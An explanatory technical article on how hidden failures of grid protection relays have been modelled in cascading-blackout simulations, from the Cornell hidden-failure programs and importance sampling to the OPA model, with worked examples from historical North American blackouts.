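# Hidden failures of protection relays in blackout models, and what they teach about simulating opaque controllers

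## What is a hidden failure in a protection relay?

A protection relay is a device that measures the current and voltage on a piece of grid equipment, such as a transmission line, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect it when the measurements indicate a fault. A hidden failure is a defect or unsuitable setting that goes unnoticed in ordinary conditions and makes the relay act wrongly after another event on the grid. Engineers introduced the term in the 1990s, after studying reports of large North American power disturbances. Researchers have since tried to include hidden failures in simulations of cascades, which are chains of outages in which each outage makes later ones more likely. Newer automatic controls, including controllers trained by machine learning, raise a similar difficulty, but their record is much shorter than the several decades of blackout records available for relays.

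### How relays protect a grid

Power from generators divides among all available paths through the high-voltage network in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition a path offers to alternating current, according to *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout in the Northeast. Nobody can direct power down a chosen line, and when a line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines. Those lines heat up, stretch and sag, sometimes far enough to touch a tree. Operators therefore aim to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single line or generator, a rule engineers call the N-1 criterion. The rule doesn't ensure that the grid would survive losing two neighbouring lines together.

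A fault is a short circuit, for example between a conductor and a tree. It draws very large currents that will damage equipment unless breakers disconnect the faulted section within a small fraction of a second. Many lines rely on distance relays to detect faults. A distance relay divides the measured voltage by the measured current to get the apparent impedance, Z = V/I. During a short circuit the current rises and the voltage drops, so Z falls. Because a line's impedance grows with its length, Z also indicates how far away the fault is. Engineers choose a region of impedance values, often a circle on a chart of resistance against reactance, and the relay trips (makes its breaker open) when Z enters that region.

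Most distance relays have more than one such region. Zone 1 covers all or most of the relay's own line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches a little beyond the far end. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000), uses a reach of 120% of the line's impedance as an example. Zone 3 reaches past the end of the next line. Zones 2 and 3 each start a timer, and the zone 3 timer runs longer, for one to two seconds according to the Task Force. The delay gives the relays nearest the fault time to clear it. If one of them fails, or its breaker sticks, the more distant relay trips instead, which removes the fault but disconnects more of the grid than necessary.

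Heavy load at low voltage also reduces V/I, even without a short circuit. If the current on a line rises by half while the voltage sags to 80% of normal, the apparent impedance drops to little more than half its earlier value. A zone 3 relay with a long reach may then trip a healthy line when the grid needs its capacity.

Protection engineers call the two sides of this trade-off dependability and security. Dependability means that a relay always clears a fault on the equipment it protects, and security means that it never trips without such a fault (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021, *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*). Designers have mostly favoured dependability, which is sensible on an ordinary day because a missed fault can wreck equipment, whereas a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can withstand the needless loss of one line. They also install redundant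 relays, any one of which can open the breaker, so each extra relay makes a missed fault less likely but a mistaken trip more likely. Thorp and Wang (2001), in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems*, call hidden failures the "natural result" of this philosophy.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined misoperations, cases where a relay trips when it should not or fails to trip when it should. As one would expect, unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. Some engineers want to change this balance, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports two proposals. One would set relays by the cost of an outage to the whole system, which would leave some lines overloaded for longer to stop a cascade. The other would replace the "any one relay can trip" rule with voting among relays.

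### Defect, exposure and region of vulnerability

The modern definition goes back to Surachet Tamronglak's dissertation *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994). After studying the annual disturbance reports of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), Tamronglak concluded that the most troublesome relay failures were those that could stay hidden until an abnormal state of the grid exposed them. He defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly remove a circuit element "as a direct consequence of another switching event". He analyzed only broken hardware in detail. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a report from the same period on work at Virginia Tech, also included inappropriate settings and incorrect external connections. In the journal paper *Anatomy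 of power system blackouts*, Tamronglak, Horowitz and colleagues (1996) described such failures as dormant in normal conditions and exposed during disturbances.

A defect in a backup relay can stay dormant because of how the relay is wired. In the older electromechanical design that Elizondo de la Garza analyses, the zone 3 trip circuit has two contacts in series, one that closes when the apparent impedance enters zone 3 and one that closes when the timer runs out. Current reaches the breaker's trip coil only if both close. If the timer contact jams shut, the line can still carry power normally for years because the impedance contact is open. When a fault then occurs on the next line, the impedance contact closes and the relay trips at once instead of waiting a second or two, so the grid loses a healthy line along with the faulted one. A jammed zone 1 contact is a misoperation but not a hidden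 failure, because it trips the line the moment it jams and the staff learn of the defect immediately.

A relay is exposed when an event elsewhere creates conditions in which its hidden failure could act. The region of vulnerability is the part of the grid where an event would expose the relay, and its size depends on the relay's settings. For a jammed zone 2 timer on a line from A to B, with the 120% reach mentioned above, the region starts at B and covers a stretch of the next line with 20% of A–B's impedance. For a jammed zone 3 timer, in Elizondo de la Garza's example, it extends for 120% of the next line's impedance, so a fault anywhere on that line would take out A–B as well. Barnes and colleagues say the region usually stops at adjacent lines and substations. Relays that respond to frequency are an exception, because frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid. Elizondo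 de la Garza prefers the term "condition of vulnerability" for these relays.

One exposure can lead to another. Thorp and Wang trace a sequence on an imaginary grid with five buses, a bus being a point where lines meet:

- Line 3 trips legitimately, which exposes the relays on lines 2 and 4 and pushes a generator at bus 2 beyond its limit for reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains voltage.
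- The generator's own relay then trips it wrongly, exposing the relays on lines 1 and 2.
- Line 1 trips wrongly and may set off a wrong trip on line 4, by which point the whole small system is dark.

Each wrong trip has a low probability, but each changes the flows that determine which relays come next.

Testing finds some of these defects and misses others. Phadke (2004), in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, stresses that they cause no discernible change in the state of the network, so operators have nothing to notice. Digital relays have removed several of the old mechanical faults and can test themselves, but according to Barnes and colleagues, a self-test cannot establish whether the settings are right. Maintenance can also add errors when a technician fails to restore the original settings afterwards.

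Specialists disagree about whether a relay's failure to trip counts as a hidden failure. Elizondo de la Garza excludes these cases because another relay will eventually clear the fault, but makes an exception for special protection systems, which are automatic schemes that protect the grid as a whole, for instance by shutting down generators. Barnes and colleagues would count a local relay that fails to clear a fault, because the remote backup then disconnects additional equipment. The number of blackouts attributed to hidden failures therefore depends on the definition used.

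### A broken relay, a bad setting and a correct trip

Accounts of blackouts often fail to distinguish among a defective relay that trips wrongly, a working relay that acts on a setting unsuited to the situation, and a relay that trips correctly but still makes a cascade worse. All three occurred in the western North American blackout of 2 July 1996, which cut off power to more than two million customers. Elizondo de la Garza reconstructs in detail how that blackout began.

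A 345 kV line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming sagged too close to a tree, and its relays correctly cleared the fault in three cycles, a twentieth of a second. Twenty milliseconds later, a second line out of the station tripped because a timer in its relay had jammed closed. With both lines out, a special protection system shut down two generating units, 1,040 MW in total. The system worked as designed, but the shutdown disturbed flows and voltages across the region. Less than two seconds after the first trip, the resulting rise in current exposed a defective relay in Oregon, on the line from Round Up to LaGrande. Corrosion under a connector had cut off the relay's voltage signal. Technicians had tested and calibrated that relay less than four months earlier, and investigators judged that routine maintenance would not have found the corrosion.

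In the next important trip, no part was broken. A zone 3 relay on the line from Mill Creek to Antelope measured a mild overload and a slightly low voltage, which moved the apparent impedance inside the zone, and the relay tripped. Power swings and voltage collapse followed. Elizondo de la Garza writes that the relay did nothing wrong, but still classes the event as a hidden failure because the engineers who chose the setting had not considered such conditions. The same classification question applies to the 2003 zone 3 trips, in which the Task Force found that all the relays "operated according to their settings".

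The Federal Power Commission's (1965) report on that year's Northeast blackout describes the clearest example of an unsuitable setting. In January 1963 Ontario's utility set backup relays on five lines running north from the Beck power station at Niagara to trip at about 375 MW, well below what the lines could carry. Loads at the time were much lower. By November 1965 the average flow on one line had reached 356 MW, and an ordinary fluctuation pushed it over the threshold, tripping the line. Its power shifted to the other four lines, which tripped in about two and a half seconds. Utility officials told the Commission that the system's operators did not know about the 375 MW setting.

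A cascade simulation can only represent a corroded connector as a probability, because nobody knows which relays have one. A relay's setting, however, is a number in the utility's files, and a modeller who has that number and the right voltages can calculate when the relay will trip. If the simulation also treats the setting as a random error, it discards that information.

### What the 70 percent figure means

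Papers on hidden failures usually begin by stating that relays played a part in more than 70%, or 75%, of major disturbances. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, 1996) gives the higher number, taken from a study of significant disturbances reported by NERC from 1984 through 1988, and says relays were involved "in one way or another". *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005) gives "more than 70%" over "a long interval", without naming the years, and adds that the relays did not necessarily start the event but contributed to its cascading nature.

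The 75% figure is much weaker evidence of relay failure than it sounds. Relays open most of the breakers that open during a cascade, so a relay can be "involved" in a disturbance while working as designed. The figure also covers five years in the 1980s, and neither paper separates defective relays, unsuitable settings and correct trips. Chen and colleagues give three examples of different kinds. In 1965 a relay tripped on load current, in New York City in 1977 a number of relays failed to trip, and in the summer of 1996 relays in the West operated incorrectly. Under Elizondo de la Garza's rule the 1977 failures to trip would not be hidden failures, although Barnes and colleagues list that blackout as one.

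A second 70% figure is easy to confuse with the first. Barnes and colleagues cite an estimate that relay misoperations cause 70% of the events in which the grid loses two elements together. This estimate does measure errors, but as a share of double outages, most of which never grow into a blackout. The NERC figure supports a more modest conclusion, that a simulation of major disturbances without relays omits something present in most of them. A modeller can't use it to determine how often a relay misoperates when exposed.

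### Simulating a cascade

A simulation needs to recalculate the flows after every trip, but full alternating-current equations are slow to solve and sometimes have no solution in a badly damaged grid. Many cascade models therefore use the DC load flow, a linear approximation named for its resemblance to a direct-current circuit of resistors. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the approximation assumes that every voltage stays at its nominal value, lines have no resistance, and the differences in voltage angle between the ends of lines are small. The flow from bus i to bus j is then (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x, where θ is the voltage angle at each bus and x is the reactance of the line. OPA, another blackout simulator of similar detail, uses the same approximation. It is fast, but it leaves out the low voltages that helped to trip the Mill Creek relay, so a DC model cannot calculate the apparent impedance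 that a distance relay would measure in a stressed grid.

When the surviving lines and generators cannot meet demand, operators or automatic devices shed load, meaning they disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest. Simulators compute how much load to shed. Chen and colleagues use a program to find the smallest amount that brings all flows back within limits, and they take this lost load as the size of the blackout.

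Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning very large blackouts are far more common than they would be under an exponential law. For example, if the chance of a blackout halved with every additional 1,000 MW of lost load, a 10,000 MW blackout would be about 500 times rarer than a 1,000 MW one. Under a power law in which the chance halved with every doubling of size, it would be only ten times rarer. Chen and colleagues point to evidence of a power law in North American records from 1984 to 1999, which contain about 400 major disturbances. One possible explanation is cascading, in which each outage in a heavily loaded grid raises the probability of the next. If outages were independent, the probability of many happening at once would fall very quickly with their number.

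### Opaque and learned controllers

Old relays came with diagrams, so Elizondo de la Garza could list 33 hidden failure modes by tracing the contacts on paper and asking what would happen if each one jammed. This method works only if the analyst has a drawing of the logic.

An opaque controller is an automatic control that grid modelers cannot predict in unusual states. A relay may therefore be clear to the utility that set it but opaque to a researcher without access to the settings. A learned controller, such as a neural network, follows a rule that came from training rather than one an engineer wrote. Even its owner may be unable to predict its response, because a full list of the network's numerical weights does not show its logic the way a diagram would. In both cases, the problem is that the device behaves well in ordinary conditions but nobody has observed it in the conditions that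 matter.

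## How were hidden failures first put into blackout simulations?

In the late 1990s, James Thorp's group at Cornell University wrote the first simulations of cascades that spread through hidden failures. Engineers could already compute how flows change after an outage, but Bae and Thorp (1998), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, note that almost nobody had tried to model how a disturbance spreads from one outage to the next. In the disturbance records, a major event was typically a sequence of six or seven unlikely ones, and nobody knew the probability of any of them. So Bae and Thorp had to invent a rule for which relays an outage exposes and a curve for how likely an exposed relay is to trip falsely. They also needed a way to find chains of outages so rare that an ordinary simulation would almost never produce one.

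### Exposure on neighbouring lines

In their rule, a trip on one line exposes the relays on every line that shares a bus with it. This only approximates the region of vulnerability because it ignores how far each relay's zones reach.

Bae and Thorp work through an example on an invented network in which line 2 trips correctly and exposes four neighbours, lines 1, 4, 9 and 19. Each neighbour may trip or hold, which makes 16 possible outcomes. If p is the probability that an exposed line trips falsely, all four hold with probability (1 − p)⁴, exactly one trips with probability 4p(1 − p)³, and exactly two trip with probability 6p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.01, these probabilities are about 96%, 3.9% and 0.06%. If line 9 trips, it exposes lines 10 and 11 for the first time and lines 1 and 19 for the second. If lines 10 and 11 also trip, one bus loses its last connection to the grid, and four more lines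 are at risk of tripping falsely.

In the western disturbances of July and August 1996, generators tripped needlessly because low voltage triggered the protection on their exciters, which supply the current for a generator's magnetic field. Bae and Thorp therefore treat a generator as exposed to a false trip once its reactive power, which sustains the voltage at its bus, passes its upper or lower limit. Thorp and Wang model the probability of a false trip as a step function, with P_low within the limits and P_high outside them. A generator's false trip exposes every line at its bus.

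### A probability that depends on impedance

For an exposed line, the probability of a false trip depends on the apparent impedance Z that its relay measures, which the program recalculates after every trip. The probability is a constant P₀ while Z is below three times the zone 3 setting, Z₃. Above that boundary it falls exponentially, and Thorp and Wang give the formula P₀·exp(−Z/Z₃). Heavy load lowers Z, so false trips are more likely where the grid is under strain. As printed, the formula gives only about 5% of P₀ at the boundary, so the probability would drop abruptly there before declining more gradually.

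The boundary lies far outside the region where a real relay trips. Take a 345 kV line with an impedance of 40 ohms. Bae and Thorp set zone 3 at 250% of a line's own impedance, here 100 ohms, so the flat part of the curve extends to 300 ohms. At normal voltage the relay measures 300 ohms when the line carries about 400 MW (345² ÷ 300), an ordinary load for such a line. A relay with a jammed zone 3 timer would trip only once the impedance fell below 100 ohms, which takes either a flow of nearly 1,200 MW or a nearby fault. The simulation contains only the steady flows after breakers have cleared the fault, so the constant P₀ has to stand in for the brief dip in impedance that the fault itself causes.

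The defect behind the curve is the jammed timer, the hidden failure that Bae and Thorp assign to zone 3 relays in *Detecting and Improving the Vulnerable Links in the Power Network*. But their graph has two labels, one for hidden failures in a correctly set relay and one for incorrect setting and miscalibration, so the single curve covers both broken parts and bad settings.

According to the same paper, anyone who uses the method should list the backup protection on the system, the hidden failures known to affect it, what counts as a blackout, and the places where a first fault is most likely. These lists would have brought much local knowledge into the simulation, but in the published runs they are very short. The protection consists of zone 3 relays and generator relays with one type of defect each, and every line is equally likely to start an event. The zone 3 settings are also generic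 and don't come from a utility's files. Thorp and Wang usually take 80% of the line's own impedance plus 120% of its neighbour's, which comes to 200% for two equal lines, while the 1998 paper uses 250%.

### The probability of a whole path

A simulated blackout is a sequence of exposures, and in each one a relay either trips falsely or holds. Its probability, given the first fault, is a product:

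P(B) = ∏ pⱼ × ∏ (1 − pₖ)

Here j runs over the exposed relays that tripped falsely in blackout B, and k over the exposed relays that held. If two relays trip falsely and two others hold, all with p = 0.01, the probability is 0.01² × 0.99², or about 0.000098. Overloaded lines trip with certainty in this model, so their trips do not lower the product. A long blackout made up mostly of overload trips can therefore be much more probable than a shorter one with four or five false trips.

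Thorp and Wang multiply the probability of each path by the load it loses, C(B), to get an expected loss. They define the vulnerability of relay k as the sum of these expected losses over all the blackouts that involve the relay, divided by the total load G on the system:

v(k) = (1/G) × Σ C(B) · P(B)

If the path above lost 500 MW, it would add 0.049 MW to the score of each relay that tripped falsely, before the division by G. A relay can rank high because it takes part in many modest cascades or a few very large ones. The scores overlap because each blackout counts in full for every relay involved.

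Bae and Thorp give a proof that, in their model, making a single relay more reliable cannot make a blackout more likely. The proof is needed because a relay that holds where it once tripped could, in principle, lead to a worse cascade. If a sequence is a blackout with line j exposed but still in service, the same sequence with line j also tripped is a blackout too. The probabilities of these two cases sum to a value that does not depend on line j's failure probability, so lowering that probability can only reduce the chance of blackouts that require line j to trip. Bae and Thorp checked the result on a 39-bus model of the New England grid by halving the hidden-failure probability of each of its 34 lines in turn. The total blackout probability never rose, and it fell most for lines 31, 32 and 34, which are close together.

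### Importance sampling

Direct simulation with realistic probabilities would need an impractical number of runs. Bae and Thorp give about 100/ρ as the number of runs needed to estimate a probability ρ to within 20% at 95% confidence. This is because the standard error after N runs is about √(ρ/N), and 1.96 standard errors must fit within 0.2ρ, which gives N ≈ 96/ρ. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million cascade this precisely would take about 100 million runs.

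Importance sampling gets around this by running the simulation with altered probabilities and correcting the result afterwards. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on the Virginia Tech work had already applied the technique to relays. The programmer raises the chance of a false trip so that cascades happen often, then weights each simulated cascade by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

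The path with two false trips and two relays that hold can be simulated with a false-trip probability of 0.2 instead of 0.01. Each false trip then multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and each relay that holds multiplies it by 0.99/0.8 = 1.2375, so the weight is 0.05² × 1.2375², or about 0.0038. In 10,000 runs from the same first fault, this path would occur about once with the true probabilities and about 256 times with the altered ones. Multiplying 256 by 0.0038 again gives about one. Both methods are right on average, but an estimate based on 256 occurrences varies far less than one based on a single occurrence.

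Bae and Thorp's program can compute the true probability of any path from the formula, so it records each distinct path once and adds up the true probabilities instead of counting how often each path turns up. The sum is a lower bound because it omits every path that never appeared. The altered probabilities still influence which paths appear, so at each step the program draws at random between two rules. One gives every exposed line a probability of ½, and the other scales the true probabilities until the largest is ½.

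Bae and Thorp tried this on a 179-bus model of the western North American grid, with a hidden-failure probability of 0.09 and 1,000 runs for each first outage. When line 200 failed first, the program found 163 distinct sequences, and seven of them made up nearly all of the blackout probability of 0.0104. The false trips of lines 154 and 155 alone accounted for 0.0081, which is 0.09². The longest sequence in their table has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. This concentration suggests that a modest number of paths is enough to estimate the blackout probability, but it is partly due to how they defined a blackout. They stopped each run as soon as a bus was cut off, which favours short sequences, and they expected longer ones under NERC's definition, which is based on the amount of load lost.

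Importance sampling can also make an estimate worse. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, point out that earlier researchers had applied it to cascades by intuition, without working out when it helps. They show that this depends on the average weight of the blackouts of interest, with each blackout counted in proportion to its true probability. Importance sampling gives an estimate that varies less than one from the same number of plain runs if this average is below 1, and more if it is above 1.

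The path in the example passes easily. But every exposed relay that does not trip falsely multiplies the weight by 1.2375, so a path with only one false trip has a weight above 1 once there are 15 such relays. Cascades like that are quite possible when overloads cause most of the trips, because each trip exposes more relays and few of them need to trip falsely. For these blackouts, raising the false-trip probability to 0.2 would be a poor choice. Ordinary simulation has problems too. Guo and colleagues ran ten batches of 2,000 ordinary simulations on a 300-bus test system, and the estimates varied widely between batches, which included few blackouts above 800 MW.

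The weights correct only for the probabilities that the programmer deliberately changed. If relays trip falsely at a rate of 0.02 but the modeller believes the rate is 0.01, a path with five false trips is about 32 times as likely as the calculation shows, and more runs will not correct the error.

### The New York study

For larger networks, Thorp and Wang gave up importance sampling because it spends most of its computing time regenerating the same cascades to keep the statistics unbiased. Instead, they searched the tree of possible blackouts. The root is the grid in normal operation, each branch is one more outage, and each node is a blackout with its own probability and lost load. The program picks a random line as the first outage and solves the full alternating-current flows. If any lines are overloaded, it trips them. Otherwise, it picks exactly one exposed relay at random, according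 to the relays' probabilities, and makes it trip falsely. It then records the true probability of the path so far and the lost load, and goes one level deeper.

In the New York runs, lost load grew in proportion to the depth of the cascade, but the cascade's probability usually fell faster, so the expected loss eventually shrank. The program abandons a path after 50 steps, when the expected loss falls below half the average for the significant blackouts found so far, or when the flow equations become too ill-conditioned to solve. A grid whose equations can't be solved may be near voltage collapse, so the search probably cuts short some of the worst cascades.

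Thorp and Wang applied the search to a model of the New York Power Pool's system with 2,935 buses, 1,304 generators and 6,571 transmission lines. On a cluster of 256 processors, they simulated 41,053 blackouts, counting any loss of more than 10 MW as a blackout. They then ranked the relays by vulnerability relative to the worst one. Two lines out of Buchanan, beside the Indian Point power plant north of New York City, scored far higher than the rest, with 1.000 for the line to Indian Point and 0.993 for the line to Millwood. A third Buchanan line, to Ladentown, came next with 0.122, and the 25th-ranked score was 0.031.

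The study was meant to guide spending. Suppose that a new relay halves the chance of a hidden failure and that the budget covers ten replacements. Wang and Thorp's *Enhancing Reliability of Power Protection Systems Economically in the Post-Restructuring Era* found that minimising the expected loss directly gave a better set of relays than taking the ten with the highest scores. The better set contained only four of the top ten, with the others ranked between 11th and 20th, and it left out the third-ranked line. Overlapping scores help to explain this. When two relays must both fail for a blackout to occur, upgrading the first halves the probability of that blackout, and upgrading the second removes only a further quarter of the original probability. Upgrading a lower-ranked relay that takes part in different blackouts may then reduce the expected loss more. Under either plan, most of the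 improvement came from the relays near Indian Point.

The ranking reflects where relays are in the network, not their condition, because Wang and Thorp assumed that all relays share the same hidden-failure curve and that first faults are equally frequent everywhere. A relay at Buchanan scores high because a false trip there has severe consequences, however well the relay is maintained. Thorp and Wang write in their report that they did not model the New York relays, only the effect of changing generic probabilities, and that they expected most relays on the list to already have lower failure probabilities than they had assumed. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to which relays to inspect first.

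The paper cites a real disturbance of 26 April 1995 as indirect support. Someone had left shorting bars on a test block at the Volney station, so a relay there acted as if a breaker had failed, and breakers opened at Volney and at the neighbouring Scriba station. A relay at Clay station then also misoperated, taking out the line to the Nine Mile Point plant. One of the simulated cascades begins at Clay, trips lines around Scriba and Volney through both hidden failures and overloads, and ends with the loss of 1,800 MW of generation. This match was picked from more than 41,000 simulated blackouts. It shows that the program can produce a cascade similar to a real one, but a single event cannot show whether the program gives such cascades the right probability.

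### A probability that depends on load

Jie Chen, Thorp and Ian Dobson used the hidden-failure model for a different purpose, to learn whether it could reproduce the heavy tail in the recorded sizes of North American blackouts and what would make that tail thinner. They used the DC load flow, which cannot supply the apparent impedance, so they made the probability of a false trip depend on the line's flow instead. Below the line's limit, this probability is a low constant p, set at 0.01 in the base case. Above the limit, it rises linearly and reaches 1 when the flow is 1.4 times the limit. At 1.2 times the limit, it is about one half.

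They also changed what happens when a cascade exposes the same line repeatedly. In the earlier versions, the relay had the same probability of a false trip each time, so three exposures at 0.01 added up to a risk of about 3%. In the new version, the probability drops to zero after the first exposure. Chen and colleagues argue that a relay that is going to misoperate will most likely do so at the first opportunity, and that the change makes the simulated cascade spread outward, as recorded ones do. This makes sense for a permanent defect such as a jammed timer, because a relay that did not trip falsely during one nearby fault probably has no such defect. It makes less sense for bad settings. A relay whose reach is set too long may not trip at the first exposure but trip at the third, when the load has grown and the apparent impedance has moved inside the zone.

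As printed, the procedure never uses the rising part of the curve, where the probability climbs from p to 1. After each trip, the program computes the flows and trips any line over its limit. It applies the curve to the exposed lines only when no line is over its limit, so every exposed line is then on the flat part, at p. A line at 1.2 times its limit trips with certainty, whatever the curve gives. The slope could matter only if the outright trip happened at a higher threshold than the limit in the curve, and no such threshold appears in the paper. The earlier version in Carreras, Dobson and Thorp (2001), *First year progress report*, uses the same order of steps. The printed model therefore has a constant probability of false trips on exposed lines and a deterministic rule for overloads, and the dependence on load comes almost entirely from the overload rule.

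In this model, too, lines go out one at a time. If several exposed lines might trip, the program picks the one with the highest probability. With four exposed lines, this simplification is reasonable when p is 0.01, because a double trip is then about 66 times rarer than a single one. When p is 0.09, as in the 1998 study, a double trip is only about seven times rarer.

### What the load-dependent model showed

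Chen and colleagues varied the loading L of a standard 118-bus test network, where L is the average over all lines of the flow divided by the limit. The expected size of a blackout grew slowly up to about L = 0.79, which they call the critical loading, and much faster above it. The distribution of blackout sizes showed some sign of a power-law tail at 0.79 but fell off more like an exponential at 0.65 and 0.93.

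Carreras and colleagues had found a critical loading of 0.75 on the 179-bus western model. But the heavy tail also appeared above that point, at 0.85, and the shape of the distribution below it, at 0.62, was unclear. The tails are short in both networks because a small grid has limited load to lose. Expected loss rises sharply at a critical loading in both networks, so that finding is better supported than the claim that the power law appears only at the critical point.

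On the western model, cutting the hidden-failure probability p made the tail steeper but did not remove it. Carreras and colleagues report a tail slope of −1.85 at p = 0.02 and −2.24 at p = 0.005. With the first slope, a blackout ten times as large is about 70 times less frequent, and with the second about 170 times. So a fourfold improvement in every relay makes very large blackouts noticeably rarer, but they remain far more common than under an exponential law. Chen and colleagues regard this as an upper bound on what better relays could achieve, since no real budget would pay to improve them all. The tail's persistence is unsurprising if overloaded lines trip with certainty, because those trips would still happen with perfect relays.

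Spare generating capacity and the speed of the operators' response had larger effects. When generators carried spare capacity equal to 1% or 10% of the load, the power-law tail stayed, but at 20% the tail became closer to exponential. Chen and colleagues add that growing demand would eventually use up this benefit, because line limits do not grow with demand. The model represents the operators' speed by how often the load-shedding program runs, and running it after every trip instead of every fourth trip cut the expected loss by almost 60%.

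Dobson, Chen and colleagues (2002), in *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events*, compared the hidden-failure model with two others. One of these, OPA, does not model the exposure of neighbouring relays and lets overloaded lines fail with a fixed probability. In all three models, average blackout size rose sharply at a critical loading, where there was also some evidence of a heavy tail in the distribution of blackout sizes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tail comes from features the models share, namely cascading and its dependence on load. If that is right, the hidden-failure rule for relays affects the shape of the distribution less than the model's name suggests.

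### Where the figure of 0.01 came from

Chen and colleagues estimated the order of magnitude of the base value of p in two ways, neither of which used a measured misoperation rate. First, they adjusted p until the model's tail had roughly the slope seen in the NERC data, between −1 and −2, which suggested a value around 0.01. This constrains p only loosely, because a fourfold change in p moved the slope by only about 0.4, and the target range is a full unit wide.

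The second method is a rough calculation. The western grid had about 150 major disturbances in 16 years. The calculation assumes that a typical one needs five hidden failures, each with probability p, so its probability is p⁵. It also assumes that a cascade could start in any cycle of the alternating current, sixty times a second, which gives some 30 billion opportunities in 16 years. Dividing 150 by that number gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for p⁵, so p is about 0.02, in line with the first estimate.

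The agreement depends heavily on assuming one opportunity per cycle. With one opportunity per hour, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.25, and with one per minute, about 0.11. The result also depends on the assumed number of failures. With seven unlikely events, the upper figure that Bae and Thorp mention, one opportunity per cycle would give about 0.065. So 0.01 is not absurd, but the calculation can't rule out a value ten times larger.

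Chen and colleagues describe their hidden-failure mechanism as "merely a conceptual representation" of relaying, since real protection involves several types of relay that must work in coordination. They also warn that their results reflect actual grids qualitatively but not necessarily quantitatively.

### The approach today

Researchers still build cascade models in a similar way. Nazari and Varmazyari (2026), in *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems*, use a DC load flow, let one line go out at a time and multiply the step probabilities to get the probability of a path, much as the Cornell group did. The probability that a line trips rises with its overload along an S-shaped curve, which they present as covering uncertainty in protection responses, among other things. They suggest fitting the curve's steepness to outage records where a utility has them, but they choose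 a value for their own study of the 39-bus New England system.

Nazari and Varmazyari's 2026 model differs from the earlier ones in two ways. First, it divides the weight of each possible next outage by the sum of the weights, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If only one line is overloaded, it is therefore certain to trip, whether the overload is 1% or 40%. Thorp and Wang rescaled their probabilities in a similar way to steer the search, but they used the original values to compute how likely each path was. Second, only a line above its thermal rating can trip in the 2026 model, so the model never trips a lightly loaded line whose defective relay reacts to a nearby fault.

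## What does the OPA model use in place of relays?

The basic OPA model has no relays and no hidden failures. Instead, it uses two probabilities: p0, the chance that a line fails at random on a given day, and p1, the chance that an overloaded line goes out. OPA is easy to mistake for a simulation of relay errors because Carreras and colleagues worked on it in the same project as the Cornell group's DC hidden-failure program, and the two share power-flow equations and a load-shedding method.

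OPA is named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center (PSERC) and the University of Alaska. Its developers wanted to study the statistics of long series of blackouts, which does not require reconstructing any particular one. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004) write that OPA does not try to represent the details of protection systems, fast dynamics or human factors.

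### One simulated day

OPA treats each day as a single moment, the daily peak in demand, when the grid is under the most strain. A day can have at most one cascade, and the program keeps no record of the minutes or seconds between outages. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, describe the procedure:

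1. Each line fails at random with probability p0, independently of the others.
2. If a line is out, the program redispatches, which means that it recalculates how much each generator produces and how much power each group of customers receives.
3. Each line that the new solution leaves overloaded goes out with probability p1.
4. If any line went out in step 3, the program returns to step 2. Otherwise the day is over, and the total load shed is the size of the blackout.

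The redispatch uses linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a linear function under linear constraints. In the 2001 version, no generator may exceed its maximum output, no customer may receive more power than they demand, no line may exceed its limit, and supply must equal demand. The function being minimized weights a megawatt of unserved load 100 times as heavily as a megawatt of generation, so the program sheds load only when the constraints leave no alternative.

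In the 2001 version of OPA, a line counts as overloaded if the redispatch leaves its flow within 1% of its limit. Such a line never carries more than its rating, because the constraints cap every flow. When an overloaded line goes out, the program keeps it in the model but cuts its limit to almost nothing and solves again.

A cascade can also start without a random failure, if demand has grown or fluctuated enough to push some lines to their limits. A blackout can even occur without any line going out, because the program sheds whatever demand exceeds what the generators can produce. Relays can neither cause nor prevent this kind of blackout.

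### What p0 and p1 stand for

p0 covers whatever takes out a line on an otherwise ordinary day. Dobson and colleagues' examples of such initial disturbances are short circuits through untrimmed trees, bad weather and the misoperation of protection devices. Some relay errors are therefore already in p0, though only as the first event of a cascade. In the 2019 study, p0 is small enough that the whole network has an initial outage about once every nine days.

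p1 is harder to interpret because a line at its limit can go out for several reasons:

- The conductor may heat up and sag into a tree, and the relay then correctly clears the fault.
- A zone 3 relay may trip on heavy load.
- A relay may have a defect that the strain exposes.
- An operator may open the line by hand to protect it.

An operator may also relieve the overload in time, which makes an outage less likely and so lowers p1. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues say that the real-world counterpart of p1 "combines a number of factors" and so is difficult to measure directly. They adjust p1 until the model's output fits the blackout records.

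A single p1 removes the distinction between a broken relay, a bad setting and a correct trip. It also leaves out everything that would help an engineer predict a particular trip, such as the relay's reach, the voltage at its terminals and whether a fault has just occurred nearby. Nor is it a fixed property of a line, because the 2019 study makes p1 inversely proportional to the number of lines in the model. Its starting value is about 0.03 for a western North American network of 2,114 lines and about 0.003 for a more detailed network of the same grid with 22,113 lines. Adding detail to a model doesn't make the relays ten times more reliable, so p1 describes how overloads spread in a given model and cannot be read as a failure rate for equipment.

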